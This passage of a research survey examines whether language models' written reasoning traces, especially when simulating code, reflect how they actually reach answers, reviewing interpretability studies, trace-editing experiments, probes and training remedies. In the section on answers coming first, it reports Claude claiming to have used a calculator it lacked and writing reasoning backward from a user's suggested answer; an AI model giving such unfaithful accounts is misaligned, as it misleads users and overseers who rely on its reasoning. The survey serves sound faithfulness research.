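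Another approach uses a model to read the trace and software to check it. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) extracts formal steps from a model's prose about code and passes them to verification tools, because a model acting as judge can also hallucinate. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), a model judge extracts features and verbatim quotes from 720 reasoning traces, and a separate program does the algorithmic verification.

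For simulated programs, the model would turn "then 4 − 10 = 6" into a claim that `d` is 6 in the second pass, and the software would compare it with the recorded −6. The extraction could still go wrong if the model assigned the claim to the wrong pass or changed the 6 to −6. Requiring an exact quote for every claim makes such mistakes easier to find, because a person can check the claim against the quote without reading the whole trace.

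## Does the written trace show how the model reached its answer?

A perfect match with the recorded execution does not prove that a trace is faithful, because the recording contains no information about how the model computed its answer.

A faulty trace can also be faithful, if the model makes a mistake and then relies on it. Gemini's wrong 9 in HumanEval-130 is probably an example, because the later terms that depend on it were also exactly 1 too high. Abdollahi and colleagues list such repeated propagation among the ways a whole trace can fail. A trace like this is more useful for finding out why an answer is wrong than a correct table written afterwards.

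### How a model adds two numbers

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, when it adds 36 and 59. They built an approximate copy of the model out of "features", internal signals that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features influenced which. In several case studies, they also suppressed features in the original model to check whether its behaviour changed as the copy predicted.

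Researchers found that a model added 36 and 59 using two calculations in parallel. One estimates the size of the result by adding "something near 36" to "something near 60" to get "a sum near 92". The other finds the last digit from a memorised table, where numbers ending in 6 and 9 add to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. But when a user asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

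According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while its method of adding emerged separately during training.

This is clear evidence of an unfaithful explanation, but it is weaker evidence about simulated traces. The model gave the explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have contributed to it. A trace line such as `d = 7` also gives only the result of a subtraction, without describing how the model subtracted, so it can be faithful if later steps use the 7.

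Another of their examples shows that a model can use an intermediate value without writing it down. Given the code `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`, Claude correctly continued with 27. Internally, the features for 4 + 5 made it more likely to write "9", but they also supplied the 9 for the multiplication. A model may therefore have carried out a step that is missing from its trace.

Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are cases where it worked.

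### When the answer comes first

A common test of faithfulness is to put a hint in the prompt and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Lindsey and colleagues traced how such a hint entered the calculation by comparing three problems.

In one example, Claude needed the square root of 0.64, and it computed the square root of 64 internally, as its written steps suggested. In another, it needed cos(23423), which it could not work out directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation.

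In the third problem, which also involved cos(23423), the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which it had obtained by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. The true value is about 0.755. When the researchers suggested other answers, Claude's written reasoning arrived at those answers. In the square root problem, the suggestion didn't change the result.

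The text in the third problem reads as if the model used 0.8 to get 4, but internally it worked backward from 4 to get 0.8. Checking each step against the one before would not reveal this, because 5 × 0.8 is 4.

The same could happen when a model simulates a program whose comments or tests contain the expected output. To test this, researchers could put a false comment such as "returns 5" above `largest_rise` and give the model a list for which the answer is 7. If the model changed a difference to arrive at 5 and its trace didn't mention the comment, the trace would be unfaithful. Three worked examples from one older model are too few to show how often this happens, and they are weak evidence about current reasoning models.

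### Training on traces from the wrong problem

If models benefit from writing traces because of what the traces mean, training them on meaningless traces should remove the benefit. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small models trained from scratch to find paths through mazes.

Each training example contained a maze, a trace of a search algorithm called A* and a path to the goal. A* repeatedly explores the cell n with the lowest value of

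f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the distance travelled from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the distance remaining. The algorithm writes a line whenever it adds a cell to its list or finishes with one, so software can check every step. For a second set of models, the researchers swapped the traces between mazes. The path was still correct, but the trace before it described a search through an unrelated maze.

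The table shows how often the models found a valid path in three kinds of maze. Each model saw 500,000 examples.

| Training data | Loop-free mazes | Mazes with random walls | Caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free mazes, paths only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Loop-free mazes, correct traces | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Loop-free mazes, swapped traces | 83.3% | 0.2% | 11.7% |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8% | 56.2% | 62.1% |
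| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8% | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces did about as well as the others on loop-free mazes and much better on caves, even though none of the traces they generated were valid.

The models trained on correct traces also produced some right paths after invalid traces. When they were tested on the same kind of maze they were trained on, 97.7% of right paths had a valid trace in loop-free mazes, and 81.1% did in mazes with random walls. In a separate experiment with fewer training examples, the share was 51.8% on mazes that needed longer searches than any in the training data.

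Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further, rewarding correct paths. The model trained on correct traces for mazes with random walls went from finding correct paths in 56.2% of mazes to 89.1%, but the share of those correct paths that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Correct paths with invalid traces therefore rose from about 11% of all mazes to about 50%. The model trained on loop-free mazes kept nearly all its traces valid on that type of maze, so rewarding correct answers does not always make traces less valid.

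These results are strong evidence that a model can benefit from writing text whose apparent meaning is irrelevant. A swapped trace contains nothing about the maze the model is solving, so the model must have found the path another way. But the experiment does not show that models trained on correct traces ignore what they write. Those models may solve mazes differently, and finding out would require changing a trace and seeing whether the path changes.

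The models were also tiny by current standards, with about 380 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but the researchers report largely consistent results when they fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen3 8B, on the same kinds of data.

### Calculations that need written steps

The best argument that models rely on their traces comes from their architecture. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only results from earlier layers, so an unwritten result can go through only a limited number of steps before the model has to output a token. A written token goes back in at the first layer, so the next step can start from it. *State over Tokens* (2025) likewise describes reasoning tokens as what lets a process continue across otherwise separate cycles of computation.

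Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tested this on two tasks in which each step needs earlier results. One was multiplication of long numbers. The other was to find the path from the top left to the bottom right of a grid with the largest sum, moving only right or down. If W[i][j] is the number in a cell, the best sum on reaching that cell is

S[i][j] = max(S[i−1][j], S[i][j−1]) + W[i][j]

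so the model needs the results for the cells above and to the left. This is very similar to simulating a program with a loop.

Without written steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters fine-tuned on each task began to struggle when both numbers had three digits and failed completely on larger ones. With written steps, it was almost always right. Reducing the steps to numbers and symbols did little harm, so the model apparently needed only the stored values.

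Larger models also depend on extra text. In *World Models in Words* (2026), Xiaohong Chen and colleagues turned off Claude Opus 4.7's reasoning and asked it questions about physical situations. It answered 73.2% correctly when the prompt asked for a trace and 31.4% when the prompt asked only for the answer.

These gains show that the text helps, but several mechanisms could produce them. The model might use the values it has written down, as a person would. It might benefit from the extra computation it does while writing, whatever the words mean. Or the request for a trace might lead it to use a better method. *State over Tokens* therefore distinguishes reasoning tokens, which have a role in the computation, from reasoning text, which is the same tokens as read by a person.

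*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proposes an experiment that could distinguish some of these mechanisms. The model answers the same question without a trace and then with each of four traces: its own, a correct one, one with a minimal error, and an irrelevant one of the same length. If the irrelevant trace helps as much as the correct one, the content is probably not what helps. If a single wrong number in the trace changes the answer in the way that number implies, the model is using that number.

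For long programs, the most plausible explanation is that the model relies on the values it has written. A model that works through a loop of a thousand passes has to carry the state from one pass to the next, and its number of layers limits how many passes it can track without writing the state down. This argument fails if the model can use a shortcut, such as a formula for the final total.

### Changing a value in the trace

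Zhu and colleagues ran this kind of test by replacing one number in the written steps with a random one. In 8493 × 7, the ones digit gives 3 × 7 = 21, so the carry is 2. They changed the carry to 4, which makes the next calculation 9 × 7 + 4 = 67 instead of 65. The model then wrote 59471, the product that follows from the changed carry, instead of the correct 59451.

The edit did not always work, and it failed more often in multiplication than in the grid task. The largest cause of failure in multiplication was the model's use of shortcuts. When it multiplied by 1, for example, it often copied the other number and ignored an altered carry. A trace can therefore contain some values that the model uses and others that it writes down but doesn't use.

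Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, carried out the most direct test on code. They asked twelve models to write line-by-line traces of CRUXEval programs and then give the output. One of their illustrations uses this function:

```
def f(x):
    y = x + 1
    return y * 2
```

For `f(3)`, the correct trace contains `y = 4` and the output is 8. The researchers changed that line to `y = 7`, put the edited trace at the start of the model's reply and had the model write only the final answer. A model that relies on the trace should answer 14. When a model's own trace was wrong, they replaced it with the correct one.

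They measured how often the answer agreed with the trace before and after the change. Their strictest score requires both:

F = (1/N) Σ 1[yᵢ = C(mᵢ) and yᵢ* = C(mᵢ*)]

Here mᵢ is the model's trace in case i, and yᵢ is its answer. An asterisk marks the trace and answer after the change, and C gives the output that a trace implies.

| Model | Agrees with its own trace | Agrees with the changed trace | Both |
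|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 47% | 43% |
| Qwen3 8B | 55% | 35% | 30% |
| Qwen3 32B | 66% | 27% | 24% |
| Qwen3 235B | 74% | 17% | 16% |

Qwen3 235B's outputs agreed with its own traces most often but followed the changed ones least often. Somov and colleagues suggest that models that are good at code compute the output directly from the function, without using the trace. If so, agreement between these models' outputs and their own traces is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model that gets both right will always appear consistent.

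The low scores could have other explanations, though. The model may have followed the edited trace but made a mistake, since any answer other than the expected one counts as a failure. It may also have treated the edit as an error and corrected it. The program in the prompt still returns 8 for `f(3)`, so 8 is the right answer to the original question. Counting how often models returned to the original output would help separate miscalculation from the other two explanations.

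Somov and colleagues tried to rule out both difficulties. To remove the calculation, they had the model pass the trace to a tool that worked out the output, and the gap between the scores before and after the change almost disappeared. When discussing CRUXEval, they take this as confirmation that the models had been bypassing the trace, but in their conclusion they describe the gap across all tasks as largely computational. The experiment cannot easily show which interpretation is right, because a model using the tool only has to copy the trace, which does not reveal what the same model does when it produces the output itself.

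Two models were also told that someone might have altered the trace and that it should take priority over the program. With these instructions, the strict score stayed at 30% for Qwen3 8B and rose from 22% to 25% for Llama 3.1 8B. This makes deliberate correction a less likely explanation for those two models, but Qwen3 235B was not included in the comparison.

The choice of programs probably matters most. CRUXEval functions are short, and the researchers turned off the built-in reasoning of the Qwen3 models, so the results concern traces that a capable model may not need. A better test would use executions so long that the model almost never gets the output right without writing out the steps.

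*World Models in Words* reports that closed models changed their answers after 84.1% of edits to a correct trace. This looks like the opposite result, but the method was different. The researchers asked the models whether the edited state changed the answer, which drew attention to the edit, and counted any change of answer.

### Designing a fairer test

An edit to a program trace is informative only if it should change the output. In `largest_rise` with the list [3, 10, 4, 9, 8], changing `d` from −6 to −5 in the second pass doesn't affect the output. Changing `best` from 7 to 4 after that pass does, because the next difference, 5, now exceeds `best` and the program should return 5. A model that continues from the edited trace will answer 5, while one that ignores the edit will answer 7.

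The model might also react to any edit to the text, whatever the edit means. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) therefore proposes a placebo, an edit that leaves the meaning and the answer the same. For `largest_rise`, the placebo could change the table's spacing. If the answer changes after the placebo too, researchers cannot attribute the other edit's effect to the changed value.

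The same paper tests all cases, whether or not the model answered correctly. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses only cases with correct answers, which is the more common practice. This keeps ordinary failures out of the results, but it may also favor problems that the model can solve without its trace, which would make the traces look less important than they are.

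*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) tested written solutions to school mathematics problems by changing a number in the question, rather than changing the trace, and working out what the written procedure would now give. The result matched the new answer in 77.9% of cases when the original solution had the right answer, and in 7.2% when it had a wrong one. The paper concludes that, for the one model tested, a trace with the right answer usually states how the model got there. But a model could reach its answer in another way and still write down a valid procedure, so the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the written procedure usually works for other numbers too.

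Outside researchers can run these tests fully only on models whose reasoning they can read and edit. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating intermediate tokens as a record of thinking, notes that some production models show users only a summary of their reasoning. Changing a number in that summary doesn't show whether the model used the number in its hidden reasoning.

### Looking for program states inside the model

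Researchers can also look for the program state in a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. They usually train a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict part of that state, such as a variable's value, from the activations.

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a model on 500,000 programs in a simple language, where commands such as `move` and `turnLeft` steer a robot around a grid. Each program was preceded by five examples of a starting grid and the resulting grid, but the training text never included the states in between. After training, the model could write a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of examples.

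As the model wrote, the probes predicted the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle after each command. The score, which is the geometric mean of the three accuracies, was 63.2% for the simplest probe and 82.3% for the most complex.

A powerful probe might work out the state from a record of the commands, even if the model had not. To check this, Jin and Rinard trained new probes to predict the states that would result if the commands had different meanings. A record of the commands would be just as useful for this task, but the new probes were less accurate. This is good evidence that the model itself represented something about the effects of the commands. However, the programs had no loops or branches, and the model was writing them rather than simulating them.

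Probes found much less in a different setting. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) studied a model that follows variable assignments. Although the model performed the task well, the best probe predicted only 30.87% of the variables' values after each line and 8.90% of complete program states. Further experiments suggested that the model passes along the particular information it needs instead of storing the whole state after every line. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a small mechanism of this kind, in which one component marks whether a variable started as a set or a string and another retrieves that information later. A model that works this way could write a full table of states without storing one internally.

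A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains. Researchers test for use with *activation patching*, in which they copy activations from one run of the model into another and check whether the output changes accordingly.

In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Siyue Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods on short Python programs with one-digit answers. They trained a probe on each layer and copied the activations into a prompt that contained the question but not the code. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a probe could find the right answer an average of 10.7 layers before the model could produce it from the copied activations. Across sixteen models, this gap ranged from 24% to 42% of the layers. A probe that finds `best = 7` early in the network may therefore be reading information that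 the model cannot yet use.

A model can hold information about the right value even when it gives the wrong one. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), six models tracked a variable through Python programs. When they gave a wrong value, a probe found the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as a chance baseline. The right value was often the model's second choice. This could help explain silent corrections, since a model that writes a wrong value may still have some access to the right one.

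Patching can also test whether writing out steps produces activations that the model can use without the steps themselves. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copied activations from runs with written steps into runs without them. On average, 17% of the copied states led to the right answer for Llama 3.1 8B and 28% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Some states therefore carry enough information to replace the written steps, but most do not on their own.

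Neither Jin and Rinard nor Siyue Chen and colleagues compared internal states with a written trace, because their models wrote programs or answered directly. For `largest_rise`, researchers could probe the model's activations for the final answer before it writes the first row of its table. If the probe found a 7, they could replace those activations with the ones for another number. If the answer then changed but the table did not, this would suggest that the model had not relied on the table. If the answer stayed the same and changed only when they edited `best` in the table, this would be evidence that the model had relied on it.

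## Do the remedies repair the trace or only the answer?

Researchers have tried to reduce simulation errors by correcting individual calculations, training models on recorded executions, rewarding correct intermediate values, and running the code instead of having the model simulate it. Most of them measure success by the final answer, which can improve more than the trace does.

### Correcting one calculation

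Abdollahi and colleagues tested a remedy for computation errors, the largest of their nine categories, on a random sample of 439 failures. For each failure, they wrote and ran a short Python expression for the calculation the model got wrong. They then gave the model the correct part of its trace and the right value, and asked it to update its reasoning and answer again. For example, where Gemini wrongly got 9 in HumanEval-130, they would run 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 and give the model the result, 8, with its trace up to that point.

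| Model | Failures in the sample | Failures after the correction | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 155 | 57 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 131 | 56 | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82 | 36 | 56% |
| o4-mini | 71 | 32 | 55% |
| All | 439 | 181 | 59% |

People did the hardest parts of what the study calls tool-augmented reasoning. They knew from the real execution that the answer was wrong, found the mistake in the trace and worked out which expression the model should have evaluated. A model working alone would have to decide which calculations to check without knowing whether any were wrong. The 59% therefore measures how often a model can finish a simulation after an expert has found and corrected the error. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest an agent that calls tools by itself as a next step.

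The study doesn't describe a plain retry, in which the model gets the same program and input again without help. The model would probably have got some of the 439 failures right on a second attempt, because its answers can vary and the sample contains only cases where the first attempt failed. If a plain retry fixed 30% of them, the correction would account for only about half of the improvement. Another useful control would return the correct part of the trace without the new value, to separate the effect of the value from the effect of deleting the mistake and showing the model where to resume.

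About 41% of the failures remained. Abdollahi and colleagues give several reasons but don't count how often each applied. Some models did not use the returned value properly, and some made new mistakes after receiving it. Other traces also had errors in loops or branches, which a correct number could not fix. Even with the right value for term 3 of HumanEval-130, Gemini would still have to recalculate the later odd terms.

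The 258 fixed answers may not all have correct traces either. The researchers discuss the remaining failures but do not describe rereading the traces that now ended in the right answer.

### Training on recorded executions

A correction helps with one trace, whereas training could make a model better at simulation in general. In machine learning, a *world model* predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. *Debugging code world models* explains that in a code world model, the action is a program statement and the state includes the values of the variables.

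Meta released a model of this kind, Code World Model, in September 2025. It has 32 billion parameters, and *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes its training data. The team collected Python functions, generated inputs for them and recorded the local variables as each line ran. For `largest_rise` with the list [3, 10, 4, 9, 8], such a recording would begin like this, in simplified form:

```
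state:   xs = [3, 10, 4, 9, 8]
action:  best = 0
state:   xs = .., best = 0
action:  for i in range(1, len(xs)):
state:   xs = .., best = .., i = 1
action:  d = xs[i] - xs[i-1]
state:   xs = .., best = .., i = .., d = 7
```

The program's source code comes first, and the model learns to predict the rest. The data include traces of more than 120 million functions, contest solutions (some deliberately incorrect), and tests from more than 21,000 software projects. The traces leave out global variables and effects outside the program, such as changes to files.

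The team also had another language model, Qwen3-32B, rewrite recordings as ordinary prose. The prose could skip repetitive passes through a loop or explain what a step was for. The team removed a description if its final output differed from the recording's, and kept 75 million descriptions of standalone functions. This filter checks only the final output, so a description with a wrong intermediate value and the right output would stay in the training data.

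To measure the effect of the traces, the team trained smaller, 8-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of data. The models shared the first 6 trillion tokens of training and differed in the last trillion. In the table, "pull requests" are proposed changes to software projects, and "agent sessions" are records of a language model working on code with tools. In CRUXEval's input task, the model has to find an input that produces a given output. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, each of which the model has to fix by editing an existing project.

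| Data added | CRUXEval output | CRUXEval input | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 44.1% | 14.6% |
| Pull requests | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| Pull requests, traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
| Pull requests, traces, agent sessions | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Adding traces raised output prediction by 29.3 percentage points and input prediction by 5.7, but changed the score on SWE-bench Verified by 0.2 points, or one problem in 500. Output prediction, which gained the most, closely resembles the training data, since both involve short Python functions with a given input. Repairing a project also requires finding the relevant code and deciding what to change, and a model with tools can run the tests instead of predicting their results. Xiaohong Chen and colleagues cite this contrast as a reason to measure execution prediction separately from software work.

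These scores do not measure how much the written traces improved. *CWM* also evaluates full traces. Xiaohong Chen and colleagues describe the results as strong, although models of this type still fail on many string operations and long programs.

### Rewarding the answer

Reinforcement learning does not need a recorded trace to imitate. The model writes several responses to the same task, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. A common method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares each response with the others in its group:

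A = (R − μ) / σ

R is the reward for one response, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes the response more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

Suppose a model simulates `largest_rise` five times and gets the right answer three times, but one of those three traces contains `d = 6` instead of −6. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, μ is 0.6 and σ is about 0.49. The three responses with right answers each receive +0.82, and the two with wrong answers each receive −1.22. The training therefore reinforces the trace with the wrong sign as much as the two correct traces.

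Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewards for answers nevertheless improve the reasoning. Their theorem can use f, m and s from the earlier calculation of coincidental correctness (the share of faulty traces, and the probability of a right answer after a faulty and a correct trace). For a large group of responses, the average values of A are

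correct traces: f(s − m) / σ

faulty traces: −(1 − f)(s − m) / σ

If s is greater than m, the first value is positive and the second is negative. With f = 0.2, m = 0.3 and s = 0.98, the average is +0.37 for correct traces and −1.50 for faulty ones. A faulty trace that reaches the right answer still receives +0.43, but the 70% of faulty traces that end in a wrong answer each receive −2.33. Training therefore makes faulty traces less likely overall, even though it reinforces some of them.

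The effect is weaker when a wrong trace often leads to the right answer, as with a function that nearly always returns False. If m is 0.9 instead of 0.3, the averages shrink to +0.09 and −0.34. The averages also hide differences between faulty methods. A model that recognises a familiar algorithm and recalls its usual result may be right on every training task of that kind, and rewarding correct answers would then strengthen the habit. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail and that training may then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

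Yue and colleagues found that a model not trained on answer rewards can catch up with the trained version if each gets many attempts per problem, and proposed that the training adds no new reasoning. Wen and colleagues replied that many of the original model's right answers came from flawed reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its trained version on mathematics problems and counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. Its advantage was less clear on two other mathematics collections and absent on a third, which includes many physics problems.

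In a separate training run, the share of right answers with correct reasoning rose from the first training steps. But after 180 steps, when the model solved most of the easier training questions almost every time, a substantial fraction of its responses to those questions still had flawed reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter language model judged the reasoning. The researchers had it check each response several times and read some of its verdicts on difficult problems themselves, but its errors could still affect the measured improvement.

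In maze experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues, rewarding correct paths made valid traces much less common in mazes with random walls. This is evidence against a general rule that rewarding correct answers makes traces more valid. The result would be consistent with the theorem if invalid traces led to correct paths about as often as valid ones, which is plausible given how well the models trained on swapped traces did.

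### Rewarding the steps

*StepCodeReasoner*, from May 2026, rewards intermediate values as well as the answer. A language model first adds print statements to each program. For `largest_rise`, the result might be:

```
def largest_rise(xs):
    best = 0
    print(f'best: {best}')
    for i in range(1, len(xs)):
        d = xs[i] - xs[i-1]
        if d > best:
            best = d
    print(f'best: {best}')
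    print(f'return_val: {best}')
    return best
```

Running this version on the example list prints 0, 7 and 7. During training, the model predicts each printed value in order, reasoning before each one, and then gives the final answer. Software compares the predictions with the recorded values. The researchers also tried using language models to judge the intermediate states, but even GPT-4o was right only 72.6% of the time.

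The rules forbid print statements inside loops because they would make the traces too long, so the reward covers only a few points in the execution and not the reasoning between them. A model that writes `d = 6` in the second pass of `largest_rise` therefore loses no reward if it predicts 7 for `best` after the loop.

The training algorithm, called Bi-Level GRPO, applies the group comparison to each printed value separately. It also gives a correct value more credit if the later values in the same response are correct. For value i of n, this extra credit is

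rᵢ × (1 + average of rᵢ₊₁, …, rₙ)

where r is 1 for a correct value and 0 for a wrong one. For the last value, the average counts as 0. If a response gets four values right, wrong, right and right, their credits are 1.67, 0, 2 and 1. The algorithm multiplies the credit by 0.3 and adds it to the result of the group comparison. The final answer has its own reward, which applies to the whole response.

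The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 17,332 worked examples and then applied reinforcement learning. They repeated the process with parts left out. In the table, the state and path columns come from REval, the test with questions about particular moments of an execution.

| Training | CRUXEval output | REval state | REval path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 77.0% | 58.2% | 42.1% |
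| Examples, then answer rewards | 88.0% | 69.1% | 53.2% |
| Examples, then step and answer rewards | 91.6% | 82.3% | 63.1% |

The full method adds 3.6 points on outputs and 13.2 on states over answer rewards alone. Part of the gain comes from separate prompts for predicting outputs and inputs, but the state score is still 81.8% without them. This is good evidence that step rewards improve the trace as well as the answer. The table also shows that answer rewards alone raised the state score by 10.9 points, which supports Wen and colleagues.

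The main results on CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench count a response as correct if the final answer is right, whatever values the model predicted on the way. The paper reports the accuracy of those values separately for CRUXEval outputs. It was 66.3% with answer rewards and 80.7% with the full method, alongside 84.5% and 91.6% of answers right. (The ablation gives 88.0% instead of 84.5% for what appears to be the same model and test.)

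These figures contradict the paper's claim that step rewards effectively eliminate right answers from flawed reasoning. With the full method, about 19% of intermediate values and about 8% of answers were wrong. If every program had the same number of print statements, traces ending in wrong answers could account for at most 8 of those 19 percentage points, even if every value in them was wrong. At least 12% of the right answers would then have come from traces with a wrong value. The same calculation gives at least 22% for the model with answer rewards alone, so the traces seem to have improved without becoming fully reliable.

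The reward allows such cases. A perfect response earns about 2 points, half for the intermediate values and half for the answer. In one example, a response gets three of six values wrong, including the returned string, and then gives the correct string as its answer. It earns 1.48 points, while a response with as many wrong values and a wrong answer earns 0.48. The example may have been written as an illustration for the paper, since the response refers to its own "flawed reasoning steps". The group comparison still discourages the individual wrong values, but the reward for the answer reinforces the text that contains them.

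StepCodeReasoner's advantage depends on having the print statements when it answers. With them, it averages 91.1% over CRUXEval's two tasks and 86.5% over LiveCodeBench's. When asked for a direct answer on the original programs, it scores 84.8% and 77.0%, slightly below the 86.0% and 77.7% of CodeReasoner-7B, an earlier model trained with answer rewards. The researchers conclude that their model has internalised execution. A more cautious reading is that it has learned to use written intermediate values and loses most of its advantage without them. Writing these values takes about one and a half times as many tokens as CodeReasoner-7B uses.

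### Running the code

When a program and its input are available, the simplest remedy is to run the program. This gives the right output even for a long binary conversion or an MD5 hash.

*SolidCoder* (Lee and Huang, 2026) applied this idea to writing programs. In an earlier system, CodeSIM, a language model checked its plans and debugged its code by simulating their execution. *SolidCoder* illustrates the risk with a program that should rotate the list [1, 2, 3] one place to the right, giving [3, 1, 2]. The simulated check passes the faulty code, but running it gives [2, 3, 1].

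In SolidCoder, the model first lists inputs that might break a simple solution, such as an empty list, and then plans and writes the program. It still simulates the program on one sample input as a quick check. It then writes tests, which the system executes in an isolated environment with a five-second limit. When a test fails, the model revises the program, and the system keeps the test for all later versions.

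Nobody has supplied the expected answer for a new input, so running a new program on it does not show whether the output is right. SolidCoder therefore tests properties of the output. A sorted list, for example, must have the same elements as the original and be in order. But checking only the length and the elements would miss the rotation error, since [2, 3, 1] has the same three numbers as [3, 1, 2].

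With GPT-4o, SolidCoder solved 77.0% of 165 contest problems, compared with 72.7% for CodeSIM, and used about 50% more tokens. Lee and Huang then removed one part at a time:

| Version of SolidCoder | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 77.0% |
| Simulated checks in place of running the code | 69.1% |
| Code runs, but tests detect only crashes | 65.4% |
| No search for difficult inputs before planning | 53.3% |

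Replacing execution with simulation reduced the number of problems solved by 13. But running the code only to detect crashes did slightly worse than simulation, so the benefit of execution depends on having a useful test. The largest drop came from leaving out the search for difficult inputs, which has little to do with simulation. Lee and Huang also warn that the model may invent a wrong property, and that a model that writes both the program and its tests can make the same mistake in both.

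Running a program is sometimes impossible or unsafe. The program may be incomplete, need data or hardware the user doesn't have, or take too long to finish. Meta's team used automated systems to build more than 35,000 project environments for Code World Model, but older versions of a project could still fail because they needed different supporting software. Unknown code also needs strong isolation, because it could damage the computer or use up its resources. A run also covers only one input, so it can't replace a proof about the program, which has to cover all of them.

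Running the code also leaves the model's explanation unchecked. Suppose a user runs `largest_rise`, gives the model the output 7 and asks for a step-by-step account. The model can still miscalculate a difference, or adjust a step to fit the known result, as Claude did with the cosine problem. To find such mistakes, the user has to compare the explanation with the execution trace. The user could also give the model the trace first, but the model would then be describing the trace instead of simulating the program.
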